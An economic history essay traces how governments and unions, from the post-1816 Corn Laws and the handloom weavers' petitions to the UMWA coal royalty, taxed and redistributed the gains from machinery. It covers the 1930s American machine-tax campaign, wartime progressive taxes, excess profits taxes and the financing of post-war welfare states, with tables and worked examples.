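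The budget is much harder to call progressive after 1816, because the income tax had ended and debt interest cost more than four times as much as poor relief. The Corn Laws also raised the price of bread by keeping out cheap foreign grain. Lindert uses them as an example of a policy that could strongly affect incomes while barely appearing in the government's accounts.

### The weavers ask Parliament for help

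Handloom weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for a share of the gains, and they had one of the strongest claims to it. In 1823 the cotton weavers of Manchester petitioned Parliament, blaming their distress largely on machinery. The debate, recorded in Hansard, was short and mostly unsympathetic. William Huskisson, who presented the petition, said he saw no immediate way to relieve them. Peel, the home secretary, said that with food so cheap they could live in "comparative comfort".

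John Maxwell, a Scottish MP, said he had once favoured a tax on the machinery "which came most directly in competition with human labour". He now doubted that such a tax would be right and wanted lower taxes on labourers instead. The Commons took no action.

Maxwell tried again in 1835, after two select committees had examined the weavers' condition. The second committee named machinery and wartime taxation among the causes of their distress, and recommended a bill by the manufacturer John Fielden to regulate wages. When Maxwell introduced the bill, he described a weaver whose weekly earnings had fallen from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to 5s 6d in 1834, although he worked two hours longer each day.

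Maxwell's earlier proposal to lower taxes would have helped all labourers a little, but that example shows it could not have made up for the loss of a trade. He cited an estimate that taxation took a third of the income of the productive classes. If so, exempting this weaver from every tax would have saved him less than 2 shillings a week, when his weekly pay had fallen by more than 20.

According to Hansard, John Bowring, who opposed the bill, told the Commons that some members of the committee had wanted to go further and tax machinery. He said that William Gillon, the member for Falkirk, wanted a tax heavy enough to make hand labour as cheap as machine labour. Bowring rejected the idea but thought it more consistent than Fielden's bill, because raising legal wages for hand weaving without taxing power looms would give manufacturers another reason to buy them.

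In his own speech, Gillon argued that taxes on labourers prevented them from competing fairly with machines. Duties on food and drink raised the wage a weaver needed to live on, a cost that machines did not have. He also pointed out that Parliament had recently voted £20 million to compensate West Indian slave owners for abolition, and he offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers. That would have been £25 for each of the 800,000 people who, by another supporter's count, lived by the trade, or more than a year and a half's pay at 5s 6d a week.

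Ministers replied that no government could fix wages and that false hope would keep people in a dying trade. Bowring added that Indian hand weavers had starved when cheap British cloth took their markets, and that no wage law could have saved them. Joseph Hume, a radical who also opposed the bill, said he would gladly vote to repeal excise duties or introduce a property tax. The Commons voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill.

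Parliament rejected both a levy on machines and a payment to the people they displaced. In 1842 it adopted a policy closer to what Maxwell and Hume had wanted. It taxed incomes above £150, roughly ten times what Maxwell's weaver earned in a year, and reduced taxes on goods. By then most of the handloom weavers' trade was disappearing.

### Votes, schools and the first social insurance

Social spending began to grow again at the end of the nineteenth century, from a very low level. In 1910 none of the 13 countries for which Lindert gives a breakdown spent more than 1.4 per cent of GDP on relief, pensions, health and housing combined. Public schooling cost more than these four together in every country except Britain and Australia.

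| Public spending in 1910, per cent of GDP | Social spending | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.39 | 0.74 |
| Sweden | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| France | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Germany | 0.60 | 2.72 |
| United States | 0.56 | 1.42 |

Taxpayers paid for nearly all primary schooling in the countries that offered it to most children. Lindert regards this schooling as an important form of redistribution that single-year figures leave out. It raised the pupils' later wages and, by increasing the supply of educated workers, reduced the extra pay that skilled people could command. A country that spent little on the poor could therefore still be narrowing income gaps in the next generation.

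Lindert suggests that redistribution came so late because earlier societies had little to spare, their governments could not collect much tax, and working people could not vote. Only the last reason fits Britain well, because a state that took 24 per cent of national income in 1811 for a war could have found more than 1.4 per cent for social spending a century later.

British reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to many working men, and social spending rose afterwards. Lindert believes the vote was decisive, though he acknowledges that statistical studies give mixed results. Who gained the vote also mattered. The Reform Act of 1832 mainly enfranchised middle-class men, many of whom paid poor rates, and Parliament cut poor relief two years later.

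Germany created the first national system of compulsory social insurance under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who hoped to draw workers away from socialism. Laws of 1883, 1884 and 1889 covered sickness, industrial accidents, and disability and old age, respectively. Workers paid two-thirds of the sickness contributions and employers one-third. Employers alone paid for accident insurance. Workers and employers both contributed to pensions, which the state subsidised.

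The programmes barely show up in Lindert's figures, in which German social spending rose only from 0.50 per cent of GDP in 1880 to 0.59 per cent in 1900. He records no public spending on health in Germany even in 1910, so the figures appear to leave out benefits funded by contributions. Those benefits were valuable to sick workers, but they mostly moved money from healthy workers to sick ones, or from a person's working years to old age. If employers recovered their contributions by paying lower wages, workers bore even more of the cost.

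In 1908 the British Parliament introduced weekly pensions for poor people over 70, paid for by general taxation. To fund these and new battleships, the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a budget in 1909 with higher death duties, new taxes on land values, an extra income tax on the very rich, and higher duties on spirits and tobacco. The House of Lords rejected the budget, and it became law only in 1910, after a general election. The pensions were clearly a transfer to the poor, funded at least partly by taxes on the rich.

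The National Insurance Act of 1911 followed the German example more closely. For health insurance, most employed men paid 4 pence a week, their employers 3 pence and the state 2 pence. The flat contribution was regressive among workers, since it took 1.7 per cent of a 20-shilling weekly wage and half that share of a 40-shilling one. The Act also insured workers in a few trades against unemployment. Many better-paid workers had already protected themselves through trade unions and friendly societies, which were clubs that paid sickness and funeral benefits from members' subscriptions.

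Neither Boyer nor Lindert names labour-saving technology among the reasons for these laws. Some ministers or campaigners may have used the argument, but the laws themselves did not depend on it. A British worker could claim unemployment benefit whether he had lost his job to a machine or in a slump, and a pensioner had only to be old and poor. An earlier British law, passed in 1905, provided temporary work for people who lost their jobs through a "dislocation of trade", which could include mechanisation but did not single it out. German accident insurance was the most closely connected with machinery, because it made industrial employers pay for injuries at work, but it did not compensate workers who lost their jobs to machines.

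## War taxes, payroll taxes and the American campaign to tax machines, 1914–1945

On the eve of the First World War, British taxes took a similar share of income from rich and poor. Someone with £100 a year paid 5.4 per cent of it in taxes of all kinds, and someone with £50,000 paid 8.4 per cent. By 1918 the share paid on £50,000 had risen to half. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) reproduces these estimates, which Shirras and Rostas made in 1943.

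| Yearly income | Share taken by all taxes in Britain, 1913 (%) | 1918 (%) | 1937 (%) | 1941 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| £500 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| £2,000 | 4.9 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 40.5 |
| £10,000 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 68.3 |
| £50,000 | 8.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 90.7 |

The United States had no lasting federal income tax until 1913, when a constitutional amendment allowed one. The top rate was then about 7 per cent. During the First World War, Congress raised it to between 60 and 77 per cent, according to *The Heterogeneous Effects of Government Spending* (Ferriere and Navarro, 2024). Britain's top rate peaked at 60 per cent in 1920 and 1921.

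Congress cut the American rates in the 1920s, then raised the top rate above 60 per cent again when the Depression caused large deficits. The 1935 act nicknamed "Soak the Rich" raised it past its First World War peak. During the Second World War the top rate exceeded 90 per cent in both countries, reaching 94 per cent in the United States.

Taxes on inheritance rose too. Congress introduced a federal estate tax in 1916 with a top rate of 10 per cent, and by 1941 the top rate was 77 per cent.

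### What people actually paid

A top rate applies only to the last slice of a very large income, so it can be much higher than the share of their income that rich people pay in tax. *Income taxes and redistribution in the early twentieth century* (Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté, 2021) used tax records to reconstruct the whole range of incomes in Britain, Sweden and the United States, then applied each year's tax rules to a million simulated taxpayers per country. The richest 1 per cent of Americans paid only 8.1 per cent of their income in federal income tax in 1919, when the top rate was still above 70 per cent. They paid 4.6 per cent in 1939 and 33 per cent by 1946. Deductions for gifts to charity, untaxed interest on some war bonds and lower rates on capital gains reduced their bills.

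The wars also brought ordinary earners into the income tax. A single American could earn $3,000 tax-free in 1914, $1,000 in 1918 and $500 in 1943. The number of tax returns rose from 358,000 in 1914 to 7.3 million in 1921, and almost 40 million more households began paying between 1939 and 1945. In an example from Financial History (2022), a household's income rose from $5,000 in 1913 to $8,000 in 1918, while its income tax rose about thirtyfold, to $630.

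For this reason Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté find that the income tax became less progressive during the Second World War, although it narrowed income gaps more than before. Their measure of progressivity compares how concentrated tax payments are among the rich with how concentrated incomes are. Leaving aside taxpayers who change places in the ranking, the effect on inequality is:

fall in Gini coefficient = progressivity × *t* / (1 − *t*)

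where *t* is the share of all income that the tax collects. With invented figures, a tax that scores 60 for progressivity and collects 2 per cent of income lowers the Gini coefficient by 1.2 points. A tax that scores only 40 but collects 12 per cent lowers it by 5.5.

That formula counts only what people pay. Scheve and Stasavage write in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of their 2016 book, that before 1945 governments spent relatively little beyond basic public services and war. So although the rich paid far more than in 1913, much of the money went to armies, as it had in 1811.

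### Separating war gains from ordinary profit

Governments also tried to tax the profits created by war. Denmark and Sweden began in 1915, when exporters were making unusual profits by selling food to Germany, and people called the levy the "stew tax". By 1917 about seventeen countries had similar taxes. The Tax Foundation, an American research group that opposed such taxes, gave this account in a 1950 pamphlet, which Hodge reprints in *The History of Excess Profits Taxes*.

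Some early laws let a company appeal if the war had not increased its profits. But officials struggled to tell war gains from other gains, and governments needed revenue, so the taxes soon covered nearly all unusually high profits regardless of cause. Lawmakers then had to define an ordinary profit. One method used a company's average earnings before the war. Germany, for example, took five pre-war years, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the other three. The other method allowed a fixed percentage return on invested capital, and Britain combined the two.

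In the First World War, the United States measured excess profits mainly against invested capital. A law of March 1917 put an 8 per cent tax on profits above $5,000 plus 8 per cent of capital. In October Congress replaced it with rates of 20 to 60 per cent and applied the top rate to profits above a 33 per cent return on capital. The 1918 Act added an 80 per cent tax on profits above a level based on 1911–13 earnings, but for most companies this lasted a single year.

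In the Second World War a company could treat as ordinary profit either 95 per cent of its average profit in 1936–39 or a return of 8 per cent on its first $5 million of capital and less on larger amounts. After a further $10,000 exemption, the tax took 95 per cent of the remaining profit, though a post-war credit reduced the rate to 85.5 per cent.

Suppose two companies each have $1 million of capital and earn $200,000 in a war year. Acme averaged $60,000 before the war, so it chooses the capital standard, which protects $80,000 of its profit. After the $10,000 exemption, its excess profit is $110,000 and it pays $94,050. Beacon averaged $150,000 before the war, so it uses its earnings record, which protects $142,500. Its excess profit after the exemption is $47,500 and it pays about $40,600. Beacon pays less than half as much tax on the same profit because it earned more before the war.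 Carter Glass, the US treasury secretary, had complained in 1919 that the earlier tax "confirms old ventures in their monopolies".

The example also shows that such a tax treats gains from machinery differently depending on when the machines were installed. If Beacon's high pre-war profits came from machines it installed in 1935, the law counts those gains as ordinary. If Acme installed the same machines in 1942, the law counts most of its gains as excess, even if they had nothing to do with the war. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary who urged Congress to repeal the tax in 1945, said, "Normal profits and excessive profits look alike." Congress ended the tax from the start of 1946.

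The failings of the wartime laws do not rule out every excess profits tax. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) argue in *Excess Profit Taxes*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, that a permanent one need not discourage investment if its allowance for capital equals the normal return. The normal return is the return just large enough to make an investment worth making.

### The conscription of wealth

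Wartime governments raised taxes on the rich much more than on everyone else, which the need for money alone does not explain. Scheve and Stasavage argue that voters accept heavy taxes on the rich when they believe the state has favoured the rich in some other way. Mass warfare favoured the rich because governments conscripted men but not capital, and because owners of capital profited from wartime demand. The British Labour Party therefore called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labour.

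Scheve and Stasavage call this a compensatory argument and contrast it with two older arguments about fairness. Supporters of progressive taxes had long said that the rich could pay more with less hardship, while opponents said that equal treatment meant the same rate for everyone. Neither side persuaded the other for long. The compensatory argument appealed even to people who believed in equal treatment, because the state had already treated citizens unequally.

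Canada fits the argument closely. Its Conservative government at first paid for the war with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt, and in April 1917 the finance minister still rejected an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions and the left called for the conscription of wealth too, and ministers introduced an income tax in July. In the United States, the American Committee on War Finance used the same slogan to campaign for a legal limit on after-tax incomes. Common Dreams (2018) reports that it gathered 2,000 volunteers within weeks of America's declaration of war.

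The wider evidence comes from top tax rates in 20 countries since 1800. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920, compared with a rise from 10 to 17 per cent elsewhere. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel gives these figures in *Taxation as Compensation*, his review of the book. A chart in the 2015 presentation appears to put the peak nearer 50 per cent, but still shows a very large gap between the two groups. Over the two centuries, mass mobilisation was followed by top rates 15 to 17 percentage points higher, after allowing for other differences. A separate study by Juliana Londoño Vélez also found that wars of mass mobilisation raised top rates and that democracy did not (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015).

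Scheve and Stasavage also classified British parliamentary speeches about income tax. Compensatory arguments rose from less than 6 per cent of the arguments about fairness before the war to 62 per cent once it had begun.

They used the same data to test other explanations:

- **Democracy.** In 1900 countries where all men could vote had lower top rates, on average, than countries where they could not. Top rates did not rise noticeably in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Democracy may still have mattered in wartime, because in one of their statistical models mobilisation raised rates much more where elections were competitive. In another model this difference was small and uncertain. Hemel points out that they did not examine votes for women, which other researchers have linked to progressive policies.
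- **Inequality.** High inequality did not lead governments to raise top rates later. High top rates, however, did precede falls in inequality.
- **Administrative capacity.** Governments might have wanted to tax the rich earlier but lacked the officials to assess incomes. An inheritance tax needs much less administration, yet its rates followed the same pattern. The countries in the worst financial trouble were also not the ones that taxed the rich most.

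Hemel accepts the link with war but doubts the explanation. British rates peaked after the fighting stopped, and American rates stayed very high for decades after 1945, when a rich taxpayer might well have been a former conscript. The compensatory category also mixes different arguments. It would group an MP who said the rich should pay because the poor bore consumption taxes with one who demanded the conscription of wealth. Hemel suggests that bargaining power could explain the pattern as well as fairness does, since armies needed large numbers of men and the poor and the middle class could supply them.

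The effect of mobilisation varied between countries. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert, 2019) finds some evidence that countries with heavy wartime damage raised taxes on the rich much less, because politicians wanted private investors to rebuild. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) concludes that mass warfare led to higher taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent them. The link between mass war and high top tax rates is well established, but the evidence that a sense of fairness produced it is much weaker.

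### A tax on machines to pay for pensions

The Americans who campaigned to tax machines in the 1930s also wanted compensation for harm, but they blamed that harm on employers' machines rather than on the state. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, this made the campaigners' case less persuasive to voters than the conscripts' case.

The campaign had no central organisation. According to *The Machine Taxers* (Woirol, 2018), it grew out of conversations between friends and letters to local newspapers, spread across the country and eventually produced proposals in Washington. Its supporters wanted to tax labour-saving machinery to help the workers it displaced, much as John Maxwell had once considered doing for Britain's handloom weavers. The idea was popular throughout the Depression, but professional economists did not support it.

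Workers had distrusted new machines before the Depression too. The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* (1927) described hostility as their natural response and recalled the weavers who had smashed power looms. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on the history of fears about technology, recounts that Henry Ford opposed a machine tax in the *New York Times* and argued that machines created 100 jobs for every one they took. He cited his own company as proof, but growing employment at one successful carmaker could not show what had happened to workers elsewhere.

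In 1935 Philip Ickler of Portland, Oregon, made a submission to the Senate hearings on the bill that became the Social Security Act. The official record prints it after the *Statement of Nathan Cronheim*. Ickler thought the bill's pensions were too small and began too late. He wanted to pay people over 60 $50 a month if they had dependants and $40 if they were single, along with unemployment benefits. He spoke only for himself, but said that millions of working men supported his plan.

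Ickler proposed that the owner of a new machine costing more than $100 should pay $1 in tax for every $100 of its price. The charge would fall to 50 cents a year for the next two years and then to 25 cents a year until the machine went out of use. Cheaper devices would be taxed small fixed sums. American drivers had paid for the highways they needed through taxes on cars and petrol, and he reasoned that machine owners could likewise pay for the unemployment their machines caused. He also thought the tax would be hard to dodge because almost every machine had a serial number.

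Ickler expected the levy to bring in $2.5 billion a year for unemployment insurance alone, far more than his rates could have raised. At 1 per cent, raising that sum would have required taxing machines worth $250 billion, more than three times US output in 1935. A rate high enough to pay for his benefits would have discouraged employers from buying machines much more strongly, and he said he did not want to stop those purchases.

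He also conceded that consumers would pay in the end, whatever the government taxed, and that working people were the largest group of consumers. Under his plan, workers would also contribute directly, at 50 cents a week for pensions and 50 cents for unemployment insurance, or 5 per cent of wages for someone earning $20 a week. Ickler wanted these contributions partly for political reasons. A worker who had paid in would have a right to the benefit and would not feel he was receiving charity, and employers and the middle class would have less reason to object.

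### Why Social Security taxed wages

President Franklin Roosevelt favoured contributions for much the same reason. In 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, told him that the payroll tax had been a mistake in a depression. By Gulick's account, Roosevelt replied that the contributions gave workers a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, and that with those taxes in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

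The experts who drafted the pension plan expected the government to subsidise it from general revenue in later decades. The treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, objected to leaving that bill to future taxpayers, and Roosevelt agreed that contributions should cover the full cost. A tax on wages also suited the design of the pensions, because employers reported each worker's earnings and the same record determined both the contribution and the eventual pension. A tax on machines would have raised money without recording what each worker had earned.

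From 1937 employers and workers each paid a tax of 1 per cent on wages up to $3,000 a year, and the law scheduled a rise to 3 per cent each by 1949. A clerk earning $1,500 paid $15, or 1 per cent, while an executive earning $30,000 paid $30, or 0.1 per cent. The tax did not apply to income from shares, land or machines. Workers probably also bore some of the employers' half through lower wages. A separate payroll tax on employers funded unemployment insurance.

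Under the Act, the federal government did use general taxes to pay half the cost of state pensions for poor old people, up to $15 a month per person. Some critics wanted general taxes to pay for far more. Cronheim, who represented a federation of architects, engineers and other professionals, told the senators that the bill's funding was unsound. He preferred a rival bill, H.R. 2827, which would have taxed inheritances, gifts and incomes above $5,000. Those taxes would have reached the owners of profitable machines without requiring a legal definition of a machine.

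In 1939 Congress postponed the first planned increase in the old-age payroll tax, keeping the rate at 1 per cent through 1942. Time put the saving to workers and employers at $825 million over three years. The tax still gave employers a small incentive to replace workers with machines, the opposite of what the machine taxers wanted, because a company no longer paid tax on the wages of a worker it replaced.

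### Senator O'Mahoney's bill

Joseph O'Mahoney, a Democratic senator from Wyoming, proposed to reverse that incentive in 1940. His "labour differential tax" would have taxed a company's gross income minus wages and materials. Companies that used more machinery than average would have paid more, and those that used more labour would have benefited, according to *Men and Machines* (1940), a summary of the American debate in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age.

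Two hypothetical firms each have sales of 100 and spend 40 on materials. One is a workshop that pays wages of 40, and the other is a mechanised plant that pays 10. The table compares a 10 per cent payroll tax with a tax of about 7.1 per cent on O'Mahoney's base, both invented rates that would raise the same total.

| | Workshop | Mechanised plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Materials | 40 | 40 |
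| Wages | 40 | 10 |
| O'Mahoney's tax base | 20 | 50 |
| Payroll tax at 10% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Tax on O'Mahoney's base at 7.1% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The workshop pays four times as much payroll tax as the plant, but on O'Mahoney's base the plant would pay two and a half times as much as the workshop. His bill would have widened that gap by giving a tax credit to employers who used a lot of hand labour.

But the base does not measure the gain from machines. An ordinary profits tax would let the plant subtract the cost of its machines, and this tax would not. If wear and financing cost the plant 30 a year and the workshop nothing, each makes a profit of 20, but the tax would take 18 per cent of the plant's profit and 7 per cent of the workshop's. Some companies would give up machines that were only slightly cheaper than the workers they replaced. The base would also be the same for a firm with a valuable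 patent and few machines, if its sales, materials and wages matched the plant's.

O'Mahoney argued that government could not supply enough jobs and that the tax would encourage private employers to do so. The Washington columnist William Bruckart described the debate in *Labor Displacing Machinery Would Be Taxed Under New Bill*. Senator George Norris of Nebraska feared that the bill would deter inventors. Bruckart joked that he might have to pay tax on his typewriter, and called the task of deciding which machines saved labour "superhuman". That objection applies well to Ickler's plan, but less to a tax on sales minus wages and materials, which officials could have calculated from a company's accounts without looking at its machines.

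According to the New Zealand paper, the *Christian Science Monitor* thought that labour-saving methods created more jobs in the long run than they destroyed. It noted that manufacturers already paid property tax on their machines and warned that special business taxes had proved extremely complicated. But it conceded that the effect of payroll taxes on hiring might deserve another look. Cutting the payroll tax and replacing the revenue from general taxation would have removed the penalty on employing people without imposing one on machines.

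Proposals to tax machines faded quickly after 1940. Woirol gives three reasons. Economists were taking up the ideas of John Maynard Keynes, who attributed mass unemployment to too little spending across the economy, a problem governments could correct without taxing machines. Opponents also kept accusing the machine taxers of being against progress. In *Machines Versus Jobs* (1941), for instance, the columnist George Peck grouped lawmakers who wanted to restrict new technology with saboteurs of road-making machines. Finally, the campaigners offered few details about how a tax would work.

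War production then brought unemployment down from about 15 per cent in 1940 to below 2 per cent in 1944, while factories used more machinery than ever. The recovery showed that machines had not made mass unemployment permanent, but it did not compensate people who had lost a trade in the 1930s. Woirol is not surprised that the idea of a machine tax returned in the 2010s, when people again worried about technology replacing workers. By then some economists were building formal models of a robot tax.

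## How welfare states and union funds were paid for, 1945–1980

For about thirty years after the Second World War, wages in the rich democracies grew roughly as fast as productivity. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank close to the trade unions, calculates that output per hour in the United States rose by 97 per cent between 1948 and 1973, while ordinary workers' hourly pay rose by 91 per cent. Most of the gains from better machines therefore reached workers through their pay, before any government redistributed them.

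Governments also began to redistribute on a larger scale than ever before. The table combines Lindert's figures for social spending, which exclude schooling, with figures for total tax revenue from *Tax Levels and Tax Structures, 1965-2003*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Per cent of GDP | Social spending, 1930 | 1950 | 1980 | All taxes, 1965 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
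| Sweden | 2.6 | 8.7 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| Netherlands | 1.2 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 43.6 |
| Germany | 5.0 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| France | 1.1 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| Britain | 2.7 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 30.4 | 35.2 |
| United States | 0.6 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 24.7 | 26.4 |

Lindert calls a country a welfare state once its social spending reaches 20 per cent of GDP. He finds that Germany and the Netherlands were the first to reach that level, in about 1967. His 1980 figures come from a newer statistical series than his earlier ones, so part of the apparent growth in social spending may reflect a change in what statisticians counted.

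American social spending rose by 5.6 per cent of GDP between 1960 and 1980, while taxes rose by 1.7 per cent of GDP between 1965 and 1980. A fall in military spending, from about 9 per cent of GDP in 1960 to about 5 per cent in 1980, covered much of the difference. Congress had kept many of the tax increases it passed to pay for wars, which left room in the budget for pensions and health care.

### Which taxes paid

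The next table shows how OECD governments raised their money, averaged across countries. The figures for the most recent year come from OECD (2019).

| Share of tax revenue, per cent | 1965 | 1975 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on goods and services | 38 | 33 | 32 |
| Personal income tax | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| Social security contributions | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Corporate income tax | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Property taxes | 8 | 6 | 6 |
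| Other payroll taxes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between 1965 and 1975 the average tax take rose from 25.8 to 30.3 per cent of GDP. A rough estimate, made by multiplying each tax's share of revenue by the total, is that personal income taxes supplied about 2.4 points of the 4.5-point increase and social security contributions about 2.0. Taxes on goods and on company profits barely grew as a share of GDP, and property taxes shrank.

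However, governments shifted from excises on particular products, such as tobacco, drink and fuel, towards value-added tax (VAT). Each firm in a chain of production pays VAT on the value it adds, and shoppers largely bear the tax in the final price. France introduced VAT in 1954, and Germany, Sweden and Britain followed between 1968 and 1973. General taxes on consumption grew from 11.5 per cent of revenue in the mid-1960s to 20.8 per cent in 2017.

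Countries differed widely in how far they relied on payroll taxes. In 1975 social security funds received 41 per cent of all tax revenue in France, 38 per cent in the Netherlands, 34 per cent in Germany and 21 per cent in the United States. In Denmark they received 0.1 per cent, although taxes took 40 per cent of GDP. A country could therefore fund a large welfare state almost entirely from general taxation.

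In the United States, the payroll tax began in 1937 at a combined 2 per cent of wages and kept rising as more people retired. *Social Insurance and Public Assistance in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Fishback 2020) puts it at 10.7 per cent by 1999, and most of the increase came by 1980. Congress added separate taxes for disability insurance and for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people that began in 1966.

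Company profits were thus a minor source of money for the post-war welfare state. Taxes on profits and property together brought in about a seventh of revenue in 1975. Most of the rest came from wages, through income tax, social contributions and taxes on what workers spent. In *What Has Happened to the Inefficient Welfare State?* Lindert (2006) observes that to a large extent "workers themselves pay for the safety nets", and that the groups who carried the burden also voted for it.

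Social spending went mainly to people who were old or ill. Pensions grew more than any other kind in the half-century before 1960, and faster than the number of old people. Fishback finds that American public assistance for the poor never exceeded 4 per cent of GDP in the twentieth century, while social insurance reached about 10 per cent. He prefers to call the result a "social insurance state". A 50-year-old whose factory had closed could claim unemployment benefit for a limited time, but he would not receive large sums until he retired.

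Gross spending also exaggerates the differences between countries. In 2003 Sweden taxed old-age benefits at about 29 per cent and the United States taxed its social security pensions at about 5 per cent, so the Swedish government took back a much larger share of what it paid out. Americans also received more through private pensions and health insurance, usually from an employer. Fishback adds public and private benefits together after tax and finds that the United States ranked fifth in the OECD comparison, at 25.2 per cent of GDP. Private benefits do not redistribute in the same way, though, because workers without good jobs often had none.

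### Whether the welfare state slowed growth

Lindert finds no correlation between social spending and either the level or the growth of GDP per person in rich countries. Most of the statistical studies he reviews also find no reliable negative effect after allowing for other influences. He calls this the "free lunch puzzle". Economists generally expect taxes to discourage work and investment, and benefits to discourage work, so the countries at the top of the first table should have fallen behind.

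Much of his explanation concerns which taxes welfare states chose. They taxed companies, capital and the highest property incomes no more heavily than the United States or Japan did. Sweden had very high top rates in the 1970s, but companies and the richest people rarely paid them because they could claim so many deductions. Welfare states instead put heavier taxes on wages, general consumption, alcohol, tobacco and petrol. Owners can move capital abroad, whereas most workers stay where they are, and a tax on consumption does not penalise saving.

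Lindert also thinks that some of the spending made people more productive. In one study he cites, Zeynep Or compared death rates across OECD countries and found that, for a given total spent on health care, a larger public share was associated with fewer premature deaths, especially among men. No government offered young adults lifelong benefits close to a full wage, the policy on which many theoretical warnings about welfare spending are based. Lindert blames Europe's economic troubles mostly on rules that shielded established firms and employees from competition.

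Andreas Bergh and Magnus Henrekson (2011) surveyed research on rich countries in *Government Size and Growth*. In the studies they considered most reliable, a public sector larger by 10 per cent of GDP was associated with annual growth half to one percentage point lower. They accept that Sweden and its neighbours grew well with high taxes, and suggest that open trade and other market-friendly policies offset the effect on growth. If they are right, a country that copied Swedish taxes without those policies would grow more slowly than Sweden did. However, their figures are correlations, and slow growth can itself raise social spending as a share of GDP.

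Another objection is that taxes on labour reduce hours of work. In *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* (2004), Edward Prescott attributed most of the gap to these taxes. In the early 1970s the average French person of working age worked 24.4 hours a week, slightly more than the American average of 23.5. By the mid-1990s the French figure had fallen to 17.5 and the American one had risen to 25.9. Other economists reply that Prescott's model assumes people respond to taxes far more strongly than most studies of individuals show, and they give more weight to unions and labour laws. Shorter hours are also a benefit if people wanted them, although GDP records only the lost output.

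The evidence suggests that large welfare states were compatible with high incomes, but how much they reduced working hours and growth, if at all, is still disputed. There is much less evidence about welfare states that depend on heavy taxes on capital because, according to Lindert, no rich democracy tried to run one.

### How much innovators kept

Taxes on wages and spending also reached most of the gains from technology. Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the benefit of their innovations, in a period that includes all of 1945–1980.

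Nordhaus measured innovation by the growth in output from a given quantity of labour and capital. He then estimated how much of that growth appeared as profit above the normal return. Innovators captured about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and he judged that this extra profit shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors caught up. The saving to society, by contrast, continued indefinitely. In simplified form:

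share kept = *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

where *a* is the share that innovators capture at first, *d* is the yearly rate at which their extra profit shrinks, and *r* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to gains further in the future. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year for ever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. With an illustrative discount rate of 9 per cent, the formula gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2 per cent.

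*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), a revised version of the work, added estimates for individual industries and reached the same general conclusion. But the estimates depend on an assumed normal return, and a higher assumption leaves less profit to attribute to innovation. The method also counts all productivity growth as innovation, although some of it comes from better schooling or larger markets, which no innovator could have expected to profit from. An average for the whole economy can hide a few firms that kept a great deal of the gains. The data end in 2001, before the largest internet companies grew to their present size.

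The estimate also covers only innovators' extra profit. It excludes the ordinary return that a mill owner earned on the same machine everyone else bought, so the owners of capital as a group received far more than 2.2 per cent of national income. Governments could tax that ordinary return, but doing so risked discouraging investment.

### The miners' royalty

None of the taxes that funded the welfare state targeted machines, but some American unions persuaded employers to pay a levy on mechanised production. The largest such scheme was in coal.

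In 1945 the United Mine Workers asked for 10 cents on every ton of coal to pay for medical care in mining districts. The companies refused that year and the next. The miners walked out on 1 April 1946. According to e-WV, the online encyclopedia of West Virginia, President Harry Truman ordered Julius Krug, the interior secretary, to seize the mines. The miners still would not work, and after a week Krug reached an agreement with them that created a welfare and retirement fund.

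Companies at first paid the fund 5 cents a ton, according to National History Day's *Krug-Lewis Agreement*. By 1950 the rate was 30 cents. In 1952, Time reported, the union's president, John L. Lewis, won another 10 cents a ton for the fund and a rise of $1.90 on a daily wage of $16.35. An average miner then produced about 7.5 tons a day, so the extra 10 cents a ton came to about 75 cents for each day he worked. The rate stayed at 40 cents until 1971.

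The money paid for pensions of $100 a month, hospital treatment, and ten new hospitals in the Appalachian coalfields. A miner normally needed 20 years in the industry to qualify for a pension.

Lewis accepted machines as long as the miners who remained were well paid. The industry mechanised very quickly over the next two decades, according to figures from the federal Bureau of Mines.

| American soft coal | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
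|---|---|---|---|
| Output, million tons | 516 | 416 | 603 |
| Miners | 416,000 | 169,000 | 140,000 |
| Tons per miner per day | 6.8 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Royalty per ton | 30 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Royalty per miner per day worked | $2.04 | $5.12 | $7.52 |

A levy on wages would have lost most of its base when six in ten mining jobs disappeared in the 1950s, but the royalty did not, because it was charged per ton. If every company had paid in full, it would have raised $155 million in 1950 and $166 million in 1960. Unlike a payroll tax, the royalty gave employers no reason to replace miners with machines, but it also did nothing to slow mechanisation, because a company paid the same 40 cents on a ton dug by hand as on a ton dug by machine.

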